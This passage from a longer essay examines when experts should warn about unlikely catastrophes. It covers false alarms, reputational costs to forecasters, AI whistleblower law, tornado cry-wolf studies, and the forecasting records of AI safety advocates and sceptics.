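|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shepherd | £10 | £1,000 | 1% | £50 |
| Neighbours | £10 | £100 | 10% | £5 |

An audience can believe an accurate warning and still rationally decide not to act on it. When the chance of a wolf is 5%, a shepherd is right to call his neighbours, but they are also right to stay in bed, even if they agree with his estimate. More evidence for the 5% figure won't change their decision, because they already accept it.

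Paying the neighbours might persuade them to turn out. If the shepherd gives them £6 each time they do, they are £1 better off on average (5 + 6 − 10), and he is still £34 better off (50 − 10 − 6). This works because he can afford to pay and they can agree on a price. A company is in much the same position as the neighbours if it would bear the whole cost of delaying a product but only a small part of any harm the product did. However, the people at risk are usually too scattered to offer the company payment for a delay.

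The shepherd could also shout that the chance is 60%. His neighbours would then come, at least the first time, but he would have deceived them about a decision that was theirs to make.

### Three per cent in February 2020

On 20 February 2020, a group of "superforecasters", whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock had identified by their exceptional forecasting records, gave a 3% chance that the world would have 200,000 or more coronavirus cases a month later, which it did. The stock market had reached a record high on 12 February. Alexander (2020), in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, concluded that the scale of the pandemic had been very hard to foresee, and admitted that he had not foreseen it either.

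Alexander blamed journalists and officials for treating a modest probability as no reason to prepare. News outlets told readers that the virus would not become a deadly pandemic, or that flu was the real threat. He argued that if the experts behind those stories thought the chance of disaster was 10%, that figure should have been the headline.

Alexander describes the mistake through two characters, Goofus and Gallant. Goofus hears a new idea, waits for proof, and meanwhile acts as if it were false. Gallant asks how likely the idea is to be true and compares the consequences of acting and not acting. Health agencies had advised the public against face masks for years because few good trials supported them. Alexander thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that masks worked, which was high enough to justify wearing one, since doing so was only a minor inconvenience.

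An informal survey had given him the idea that people can agree on a probability and still disagree about what to do. He had asked users of a forum on probabilistic reasoning about cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that someone will revive them. Frequent users, many of whom had paid for it, gave it a 12% chance of working. A comparison group with no interest in it gave it 15%. The people who signed up were no more optimistic than the others, but they thought a 12% chance was worth paying for.

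Alexander praises two writers whose forecasts were no better than anyone else's. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci had warned about Ebola in 2014, citing an official projection of a million cases, but there were only about 30,000. In February 2020 she told people they had a duty to prepare for the coronavirus. The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote on 6 February that it probably would not be a "nightmare pandemic" but still might be, and advised readers to stock up on food. Read as a yes/no prediction, Piper's article was wrong, but her advice was good.

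The threshold formula shows a gap in the argument. At a probability of 3%, a precaution that would prevent half the damage is worth taking only if the damage is at least 67 times the cost. Ordering masks and test kits in February 2020 would easily have met that threshold, but closing every school for months might not have. Alexander says an honest article would have told readers to stop large gatherings "definitely", but that depends on how much good it would have done, which nobody knew in February. The 10% is also his own supposition. He asks what probability the journalists had in mind and suspects many had none.

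A journalist at UnHerd reviewed his own early coverage of the pandemic with Alexander's argument in mind. The forecaster Tom Liptay told him that a government should prepare for an outcome near the bad end of the range, rather than the middling one, in the hope of avoiding it. On this view, ministers could fairly say they had not seen the pandemic coming and still be at fault for doing so little about the possibility.

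### The case against warning about everything

A government that issued a warning whenever a danger passed somebody's threshold would issue a great many, and Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2019) argue in *Efficient Warnings, Not “Wolf or Puppy” Warnings* that this does harm. They worry more about identical warnings for unequal dangers than about false alarms. Wolves and puppies can both bite, but villagers who heard "Wolf or puppy!" whenever either appeared would soon stop listening, because puppies are much more common.

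They divide the people who see a warning on a product into four groups, according to whether the product is good for them on balance and whether they stop using it. Suppose that 1,000 people use a product that is bad for 100 of them and good for the other 900. The sums below are invented:

| | People | Gain or loss each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should stop, and do | 60 | +50 | +3,000 |
| Should stop, but carry on | 40 | −1 | −40 |
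| Should carry on, but stop | 90 | −10 | −900 |
| Should carry on, and do | 810 | −1 | −810 |

The losses of 1 represent the worry that a warning causes people who keep using the product. In total, the warning has a net benefit of 1,250. If it scared off 400 of the 900 people who should keep using the product, instead of 90, the total would be −1,540, even though everyone in real danger responded as before.

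Something similar happened in 2001, when the US Food and Drug Administration advised women of childbearing age to avoid fish species that contain a lot of mercury. Robinson and colleagues cite an analysis of shop-scanner data by Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward, who found that households at risk bought less fish of every kind, so they consumed less of the healthy fats as well as less mercury. The net harm to health was worth about $30 per household. If they had switched to low-mercury fish, they would have gained a health benefit worth $587.

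California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, is the main example of a wolf-or-puppy system. Businesses must post a warning if a product exposes people to a listed chemical that gives them more than a 1 in 100,000 lifetime risk of cancer. By 2018 the list had over 800 chemicals. Smoking is more than 10,000 times as dangerous as the risk that triggers a warning, yet when Viscusi showed consumers the wording, 69% thought it meant a risk as large as the one described by the 1966 cigarette warning. So people who notice such a warning may take it too seriously. Robinson and colleagues expect people who see it everywhere to ignore it, but they offer less evidence for this, and they call it reasonable speculation that each new warning draws attention away from earlier ones.

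Warnings can also work by changing the behavior of people who didn't need to read them. After the United States required food labels to list trans fats, Americans' consumption of trans fats fell by about 78% between 2003 and 2012. Manufacturers had changed many of their recipes, although lawsuits and local bans also pushed them to do so.

Forecasters should grade their warnings, because the public can't respond sensibly if a one-in-a-million danger and a one-in-ten danger sound alike. Robinson and colleagues complain that groups who issue warnings rarely admit that a risk is only moderate. The Doomsday Clock, for example, which gives the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' estimate of how close the world is to catastrophe, had not stood more than ten minutes from midnight since 1998.

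Ugarov and colleagues tested whether people can tell a good alarm from a bad one. Their 207 participants could pay $5 to avoid losing $20 if they drew a black ball, and could also buy a hint about the colour. If the chance of a black ball is 10%, a perfect hint is worth $1.50 to a risk-neutral person. A hint that wrongly signals black on a tenth of the safe draws is worth 45 cents less. A hint that misses a tenth of the black balls is worth only 15 cents less, because black balls are rare.

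The participants did not make this distinction properly. They paid too much for poor hints and too little for good ones, and when black balls were rare, they did not lower what they paid enough to account for false alarms. This might encourage people who fear that the public is too hard on false alarms. But the result comes from a game with coloured balls and $20 at stake, and the participants were told the error rates, which hardly anybody knows for a real forecaster.

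### What a false alarm costs the expert

Experts who decide whether to warn have their own costs and benefits to consider. Suppose an expert gains G in reputation if she warns and the disaster happens, and loses R if she warns and it does not. If she cared only about her reputation, she would warn when pG > (1 − p)R, that is, when

p > R/(R + G)

Suppose an expert weighs only the embarrassment of being wrong against the credit for being right. If the two are equal, she will warn only about dangers she thinks are more than 50% likely. The public might want to hear about any danger above 1%. She would then keep quiet about every danger between 1% and 50%, which covers most of the unlikely catastrophes that people would want to hear about. Real experts also care about other people and may fear blame for staying silent, so their thresholds should be lower.

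In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) looked for this reluctance in ten studies with 5,342 participants. In the first, 397 Americans imagined being experts on biological risks who saw a 5% chance that an extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Without the vaccine, the virus would kill millions. If the virus never emerged, the money would be wasted.

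This warning is well worth giving. Even if the virus killed only one million people, a 5% chance of that means 50,000 expected deaths, and preventing them would cost $200,000 each. US government agencies commonly value preventing one death at $10 million or more.

Half the participants imagined giving a warning under their own names, and half imagined giving it anonymously. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the named group and 5.25 in the anonymous group, while worry about blame averaged 4.12 and 2.90. The difference is clear but moderate, and even the named group was, on average, slightly more inclined to warn than not.

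The fear of blame was greater for unlikely dangers. In another study, 539 Americans imagined warning about a storm. Some read that it had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and the rest that it had a 99% chance of killing one million, so the expected deaths were nearly equal. Participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous when the storm was unlikely. Chinese participants were more willing than Americans to pay for anonymity whether the storm was likely or unlikely. Among 498 elected local officials in the United States, who imagined warning of a loss of public revenue, the difference between unlikely and likely losses was in the same direction, but only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

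Caviola and colleagues also asked 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences to imagine warning society and government about risks from advanced AI over the next five years. One risk was unlikely but severe, the other was likely but moderate, and the researchers were to treat both as equally important to prepare for. Their average worry about criticism was 3.56 for the unlikely risk and 2.96 for the likely one. The study measured their worry, so it does not show how many would have kept quiet.

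People were much more willing to warn about an unlikely disaster if somebody else already had, because they would share the blame. They were also more willing when they could point to objective evidence, such as an asteroid that anyone could see through a telescope. The first researcher to describe a speculative danger has neither advantage.

All of these questionnaire answers concern hypothetical situations, and experts facing a real decision may be braver or more timid than they expect. The results are better evidence that people see a reputational penalty than of how many warnings it prevents.

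### Whether the fear of blame is justified

The penalty seems to be real, because people are prone to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. Suppose a friend offers you $10 if a die lands on four, and you pay $1 if it doesn't. Accepting is a good decision because you gain 83 cents on average, although you will lose five times in six. Someone with outcome bias would call you foolish for accepting if you lost.

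Caviola and colleagues found that people judged someone's decision to warn about a danger as less justified when told that the danger had not happened. A sample of judges and lawyers did the same, even though their profession requires them to judge conduct by what a person knew at the time.

If an expert says a disaster has a 5% chance of happening in a given year and it doesn't happen, that is only very slight evidence against her and no reason to dismiss her. The short story *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* ends with sensible advice for the villagers, which is to ask of the next warning how likely the danger is and whether that likelihood justifies precautions.

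Experts may lose standing before anyone can know whether they are wrong. Huw Price, a philosopher of science, gives the example of cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions can release useful energy at around room temperature. Two chemists announced it in 1989, other laboratories failed to reproduce it, and the subject became a standard example of bad science. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) says it fell into a "reputation trap". Scientists outside the field won't examine new results for fear of damaging their own reputations, and nobody listens to the scientists inside it, so evidence cannot restore their standing. Price says he felt the effect himself when a physicist on the selection committee for an anthology of science writing vetoed his article on the subject.

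Price fears that the same thing could happen to a warning of catastrophe. Such dangers are new and rare, so the first people to study them have little data and must speculate, and colleagues may dislike them as both doomsayers and eccentrics. In 2012 Price began planning the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the astronomer Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn. When he told Rees that some of its subjects seemed "a bit flakey", Rees replied that this was why the project mattered. They hoped that Cambridge's reputation would make neglected risks respectable enough to study, so that people could find out which ones were serious.

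Price argues that investigating a false claim wastes a little money, while ignoring a true one could be disastrous. His own example shows why scientists have reputational barriers. In 2015 he was impressed by Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a working cold fusion reactor, and thought fraud and measurement error were looking less and less likely as explanations. Rossi's financial backers later refused to pay him after a year-long test, and by the end of 2017 Price doubted that Rossi had what he claimed. Scientists who had ignored Rossi because of his reputation saved some time.

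Price accepts that most fringe ideas fail and that reputation traps are often useful. His argument works best for cheap responses. In the threshold formula, a small cost C justifies action at a small probability p, so a danger can be much too unlikely to justify a $10 billion vaccine but likely enough to justify a $1 million study. An expert who asks for the study first also risks less of her reputation.

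### Anonymous channels, routine reports and joint letters

If an expert can warn anonymously, R falls to zero and she has no reputational reason to keep quiet. Caviola and colleagues recommend anonymous systems where they are feasible. But R also falls to zero for cranks and people with a grudge, and the audience can no longer look up anyone's record. In the virus study, participants knew that decision-makers would take their warning seriously whether or not they signed it. A real official might well give an unsigned warning low priority. Caviola and colleagues suggest publishing the warner's expertise, evidence and perhaps type of employer, but not the name. If only a dozen people work on a problem, their colleagues could probably still guess who gave the warning.

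An institution could instead require its experts to list every danger they see at regular intervals, with an estimate of how likely each one is. An expert who answers a routine question looks less like an alarmist than one who volunteers the same answer. The risk is that the list fills with minor dangers. Companies going public already have to disclose their risks, and Robinson and colleagues note that the resulting lists run to dozens of items, among which the important ones are hard to find. Probabilities would help readers sort the list, and they also protect the expert. When a danger did not materialise, study participants blamed the person who had warned of it less, and trusted her more, if she had said how unlikely it was.

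Joint letters solve the problem of going first. In a simulation by Caviola and colleagues, the people who thought a danger most likely, or who worried least about blame, spoke up early and made it easier for the rest. But a reader can't treat 100 signatures as 100 separate judgements if many signed because others had. Signatories also have to agree on the wording, which tends to keep numbers out. The one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI that the Center for AI Safety published in 2023 had hundreds of signatories but gave no probability, so nobody will be able to score its accuracy.

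### The "Right to Warn" letter and the law

Employees of AI companies who speak out can lose money as well as their reputations. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the law had offered him little protection.

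In June 2024 he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of the thirteen withheld their names. The signatories said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protected them little because they cover reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff report anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

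California has since addressed part of this with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law forbids developers of the most powerful AI models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous way to report internally. These protections cover only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents as part of their job, so an engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work may not be protected. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrow coverage to late amendments. *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short* (Khalid, 2026), an interview with Winshell, reports critics' view that the law no longer protects whistleblowers effectively.

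New York Attorney General Letitia James has invited people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file complaints through a new confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*. From January 2027 the state's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish their safety measures and report incidents promptly, so some information should come out without anyone having to volunteer it.

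No federal law deals specifically with AI whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger, even if no law forbids the danger. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups that back the bill. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes it as still pending on 5 November 2026, after Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, has also circulated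 a draft bill that would protect whistleblowers, but Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) calls it an early, private draft.

Even a good statute would leave employees with the problem of proving retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor colleagues wondering whether to speak up can tell who is right.

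The federal bill would protect an employee who reasonably believes a danger exists, whether or not the harm happens. This is the right test for a warning about a 5% risk, because it depends on what the employee knew at the time. But a judge would have to apply the test, probably after the harm had failed to happen, and the judges and lawyers in Caviola and colleagues' sample found warnings less justified in that situation.

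## What false alarms do to later warnings

A false alarm may damage an expert's reputation, but it could do much more harm to the people she warned if they ignore her next warning and the danger is real. In the cry-wolf effect, false alarms make people respond less to later warnings. If the effect is large, even a forecaster who doesn't care about her own reputation has a reason to keep quiet about unlikely dangers. Researchers have studied the effect most closely in American tornado warnings, about three in four of which are false alarms.

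### Tornado warnings

The US National Weather Service issues a tornado warning for a specific area and period, and counts it as a false alarm if no tornado touches down there before the warning expires. Most early studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes found that past false alarms made little difference to how people responded to the next warning.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used counts of deaths and injuries rather than people's accounts of what they had done. They compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the United States with high and low false alarm ratios (the share of warnings that were false alarms), holding other factors constant. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, which is roughly the typical gap between a place and the average, a tornado could be expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and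 injure 14% to 32% more. This difference is large, but it is only indirect evidence of a cry-wolf effect. People may have died because they ignored the warning, or because places with many false alarms are more dangerous in some way that the analysis did not include.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) completed 804 telephone interviews with households between 2008 and 2010. They called within a few weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings, each in a different place. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. For every ten percentage points higher the ratio was, the odds that someone had acted were about 18% lower. If 70% of people acted in one county, about 66% would act in a county whose ratio was ten points higher. Having no family emergency plan was associated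 with as large a drop in those odds as a ratio nearly 40 points higher.

Oddly, the same people did not seem to notice the false alarms. When asked to rate how often false alarms happened in their area, from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"), 65% answered 1 or 2, although most of the areas had false alarm ratios above 50%. The actual ratio did not predict people's answers once the researchers allowed for other factors, and those answers did not predict whether people had taken shelter. Perhaps people stop taking shelter after several false alarms without keeping count of them, or perhaps the counties differed in some other way. The ratio could take at most 17 values, one for each place, so the effective sample for this question is much smaller than 804. Only 11% of the households the researchers tried to reach took part, and Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about the result.

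People also disagree about what a false alarm is. In the same interviews, 41% described it as a reasonable warning of something that then did not happen, while 35% described it as a warning that nobody should have given, and a few of them suspected lies. About 7% thought of siren tests and faults. The National Weather Service does not tell people afterwards that a warning was false, so each household decides for itself. If a tornado passes five miles away, neighbors may disagree about whether the warning was a false alarm or they had a narrow escape.

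Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four surveys with 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found no sign that false alarms made people complacent. Neither a county's false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people took protective action. As in the earlier interviews, people thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their impressions were unrelated to the county's record. Those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. This may be because people who pay close attention to the weather both notice more false alarms and respond to more warnings.

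### Why the results differ

These studies measured different things. Deaths are the outcome that matters most, but a regression on deaths cannot show what people did before the tornado arrived. Surveys can, but they rely on memory and include only survivors. Trainor and colleagues counted looking for more information as a protective action, but they also found that people in counties with high false-alarm ratios were less likely to take shelter. Counties with many false alarms may also have unusual storms, sirens or forecasters, so none of these comparisons can prove that the false alarms themselves changed people's behaviour.

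In a laboratory experiment, researchers can control who gets false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had participants decide, over a series of nights, whether to salt a town's roads. Participants saw a forecast of the overnight low and advice from a computer aid, and paid a large penalty if they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing. Different groups received different rates of false alarms. Both very high and very low rates led to worse decisions, and lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding a probability to the forecast improved participants' decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

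The participants learned after every trial whether the advice had been right, which people in a real town often do not, so the experiment may exaggerate how much people learn from false alarms. They also had only points or money to lose, so it may understate how seriously people take a siren. Together, the studies suggest that a very high false alarm ratio can somewhat reduce people's response, but none suggests that one or two false alarms make people ignore later warnings.

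Even if the effect is real, forecasters should not necessarily warn less. Suppose a forecaster issues 100 tornado warnings, 25 of which are followed by a tornado, and 60% of people act on each warning. She then raises her threshold and issues only 60, of which 20 are correct. Her false alarm ratio falls from 75% to 67%. If the link that Trainor and colleagues found is causal, the share of people who act rises to about 64%.

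| | Warnings | Tornadoes warned of | Share of people who act | Tornadoes × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 25 | 60% | 15.0 |
| After | 60 | 20 | 64% | 12.8 |

Fewer people end up protected, because the gain in response is smaller than the loss from five tornadoes with no warning. If she could drop the same 40 warnings and miss only one more tornado, the total would rise to about 16. So she should cut false alarms when better radar or better science lets her, but be wary of doing it just by issuing fewer warnings. Simmons and Sutter reached a similar conclusion from their casualty figures. They estimated that false alarms and how much notice a warning gives matter about equally, and that the National Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

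### How much a quiet year should change anyone's mind

People may respond to false alarms too much or too little, and to tell which, one needs to know how much they *should* respond. Suppose a forecaster says that the chance of a flood is 10% a year and a critic says 1%. A listener thinks they are equally likely to be right. A year passes with no flood. The probability that the forecaster is right is now

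(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.48

If each year is independent of the others, the 0.90 and the 0.99 are multiplied in again for every further quiet year:

| Quiet years | Probability that the forecaster is right | Chance of a flood next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 48% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 28% | 3.5% |
| 24 | 9% | 1.8% |

The last column averages the two forecasts, weighting each by how much the listener believes it. After ten false alarms he has good reason to prefer the critic, but his own estimate of the danger has fallen by only about a third. If a 1% chance justifies a precaution, he should still take it after 24 false alarms.

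A more confident forecaster should lose credibility much faster when the event doesn't happen. If she had said 90% instead of 10%, a single quiet year would reduce the listener's belief in her from 50% to 9%. One failed warning of a 90% risk counts against her about as much as 24 failed warnings of a 10% risk. An audience that remembers only that she "predicted a flood" cannot tell which kind of warning she gave, which is another reason for her to state a number.

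The figure for ten years depends on the outcomes being independent, which is rare. If ten experts warn of the same flood this spring and it doesn't come, only one predicted flood has failed to occur, so belief should fall to 48%, not 28%. Ten warnings over ten years can have a milder form of the same problem. A long drought might keep the river low for the decade, and those dry years would be weak evidence about the risk once the drought ends. The town might also have raised its riverbanks after the third warning, and the later quiet years would then be poor evidence of what would have happened without the higher banks.

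Survival is especially weak evidence about the risk of human extinction. Suppose the risk is 10% a century on 1,000 planets and 1% a century on another 1,000. After a century, people are still alive on about 900 of the dangerous planets and 990 of the safer ones. On all of these planets, every past warning of extinction has been a false alarm. A survivor who doesn't know which kind of planet she lives on can conclude that it is slightly more likely to be the safer kind, by 52% to 48%. Some philosophers think even this is too much, since she could not have observed anything else. She also can't check whether extinction forecasts are calibrated, because nobody would be alive to record a correct one. She would learn more from near misses and from smaller disasters with the same cause.

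### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

Critics of AI warnings often point to a record of failure. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) presents fear of AI as the latest in a long series of predicted catastrophes that includes nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT), quotes the writer Casey Mock in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026). Mock says that the predictions of AI "doomers" have been wrong "nearly without exception". The journalist Kevin Roose, who is more sympathetic to the warnings, has said that people are starting to discount them because companies keep releasing new systems and the world doesn't end.

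Palladium's list mixes predictions that failed with predictions that nobody has tested. The mass starvation that some experts forecast for the 1970s did not happen, but the claim that a nuclear war would destroy civilisation is untested because no such war has taken place. The list is still a fair reason to start with a low probability for any new story about the end of the world, and to ask what specific evidence supports it.

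Mock's claim would be more damaging if critics could name the failed predictions. One writer who is worried about AI asked on Twitter for specific predictions of an AI catastrophe that had proved false, and nobody supplied one. Critics often cite OpenAI's decision in 2019 to delay the release of its model GPT-2, but that decision was about disinformation and similar misuse, not extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2023 that AI might become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast a false alarm before 2043.

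The search did find some overcautious proposals. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, classed seriously misaligned models trained with more than 10^23 arithmetic operations as potential threats to human existence. At least one model above that compute threshold, Meta's Llama 2, was already available to the public. Proposing to test a model is different from predicting that it will cause a disaster, but a reader who sees many such proposals can easily miss the difference.

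This search gives the defence only modest support. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the question, and many of them shared the writer's views. Forecasters can also easily avoid false predictions by never giving a date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Clarke and Eddy considered as a possible Cassandra, has repeatedly declined to say when he expects disaster. That may be honest, since he may not know, but it means that a year without disaster cannot count against him. The writer who ran the search accepted a deadline, and said that if AI capable of overpowering humanity did not appear within ten years, it would be fair to say that the safety movement had cried wolf.

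### When the risk is growing

The blogger Scott Alexander replies differently in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. He imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. His doctor says that 100 mg may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had said only that nobody knew which dose would be dangerous, and this was true every time.

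Alexander thinks critics of AI regulation make the patient's mistake. They say that safety advocates worried about models trained with 10^23 operations, then 10^24, and now 10^25, even though the first two turned out to be safe. He argues that it would be surprising if AI never became able to do serious damage, so the only question is when, and it makes sense to keep checking.

The arithmetic supports him if the danger works like the drug. Suppose the patient will raise the dose in ten equal steps, and the doctor is sure one of them will be fatal but has no idea which. The first step carries a risk of 1 in 10. If the patient survives five steps, the sixth carries a risk of 1 in 5. Each "false alarm" makes the next step more dangerous because fewer steps remain that could be the fatal one.

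In real life the doctor doesn't know how many steps there are. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the scale has 10 steps or 100. The risk of the first step is then 5.5%. After five safe steps, the probability that she is on the short scale has fallen from 50% to 34%, but the risk of the next step has risen to 7.6%. So the patient can be wrong to feel safer even when he has good reason to trust her pessimistic theory less than he did at first.

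The argument does not apply to every repeated warning. Alexander's own counterexample is a woman who says before each election that the Republicans will make themselves dictators if they win. The chance of this doesn't rise towards certainty with each election, so if she keeps giving it a high probability and it never happens, people should soon stop trusting her. If she says 2% each time, they should lose trust only slowly.

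Much of the dispute about AI is therefore about which case AI resembles. Few people deny that AI systems are becoming more capable. But this makes catastrophe more likely only if more capable systems are harder to control or more useful to people who want to do harm, and if safeguards do not improve as quickly. Someone who expects safeguards to keep up can accept everything Alexander says about drugs and still deny that the risk is rising. His argument also sets no limit on how much to spend on caution. That amount depends on the action threshold at each step.

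### The forecasters' record

People can now check some of the detailed predictions that AI forecasters have made. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon become far more capable than people. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's promise of silence. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's first year with actual events and found that progress on the measures the group could quantify was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, events that the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would come in mid-2029. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the authors moved their forecast for human-level AI to between 2029 and 2032.

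The authors graded themselves, and some of the grades depend on disputed measurements, such as how much AI tools speed up programmers. In a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project blog, someone who appears to be one of the authors wrote that they had overestimated this speed-up at the start of 2025, before a study by the evaluation organisation METR suggested a lower figure. As a result, the person wrote, the scenario arguably got too harsh a grade.

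Since then they have moved their dates earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, reported that AI programming had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved the dates slightly earlier still and admitted that their original method had "huge weaknesses". In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR was right, this acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. All of them now expect an AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers to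 arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

A forecaster who changes her mind when the evidence changes is doing her job. But if she publishes a new forecast every few months, one is likely to be close to the truth, and she may be tempted to remember that one. Judging the AI Futures Project fairly would require scoring every version of its forecast. The technology writer Ramez Naam also disputes the current version in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Using figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, he finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research work than *AI 2027* and extrapolations of METR's tests suggest, and that the gap grew between June and October. He adds that many of the same forecasters have been "stunningly accurate" on other matters.

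Other records are mixed. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. That is 48% correct, or 57% if partly correct predictions count as half. These rates are hard to interpret because they depend on how difficult the predictions were. A forecaster could score 100% by predicting only that next year's models will be better than this year's. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that forecast human-level AI by 2027. Three of the essay's major predictions were on track in mid-2026, four were still open or too early to grade, and one, that freely available models would fall behind, was clearly wrong.

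Experts as a group have tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI specialists and superforecasters, said in 2026 that recent test results suggest the median expert in its surveys is substantially underestimating it.

### The sceptics' record

If false alarms should make people trust forecasters less, false reassurances should also make them trust skeptics less. In a 2026 open letter, Alexander reviewed the psychologist Steven Pinker's record on AI. By his account, Pinker doubted in 2019, when GPT-2 was new, that AI would become much more intelligent, and repeated his doubts in 2022 and 2023. Marcus had observed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed when asked how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then added another. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and GPT-4 did. In 2023 Pinker said of AI,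 "I doubt it will improve exponentially," and noted that a chatbot had failed to work out that someone alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took part in the 2022 exchange, recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that he and Alexander were struck by GPT-3's abilities, while Pinker and Marcus were struck mainly by its blunders. Aaronson and Alexander have done much better at predicting whether the blunders would persist. However, Alexander is Pinker's opponent and chose the examples himself. Pinker also gave no probabilities, so nobody can score him, and neither did most sceptics or many of the people they criticise. An observation that a model fails at something today is also not a forecast, although readers naturally take it as a hint about the future.

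Bets can help because they have a date and an agreed test, which make it harder for whoever is wrong to explain the result away. The writer Freddie deBoer says he will take claims about AI seriously only when people can show him the effects now, yet his *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* (2026) proposes a bet on the next three years.

### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of catastrophe

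Neither Pinker's mistakes about what AI could do nor Alexander's correct prediction that models would learn to count trophies shows which of them is right about whether AI will kill everyone. In the subtitle of *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker grants that the dangers of AI are real but says that "doomerism" may be counterproductive.

The two questions come together in a simple product. The chance of a catastrophe from very capable AI by a given date is

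P(such AI exists by then) × P(catastrophe, if it does)

Suppose two people agree that the first probability is 60%. One thinks such an AI would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other thinks 1%, so their overall estimates are 18% and 0.6%. If the AI arrives on time, the estimates rise to 30% and 1%, which still differ by a factor of 30. Every graded prediction described above concerns the first probability. A good record on those predictions should worry people who dismissed the danger because they thought powerful AI was a century away, but it should hardly change the minds of people who expected powerful AI soon and thought it would be controllable.

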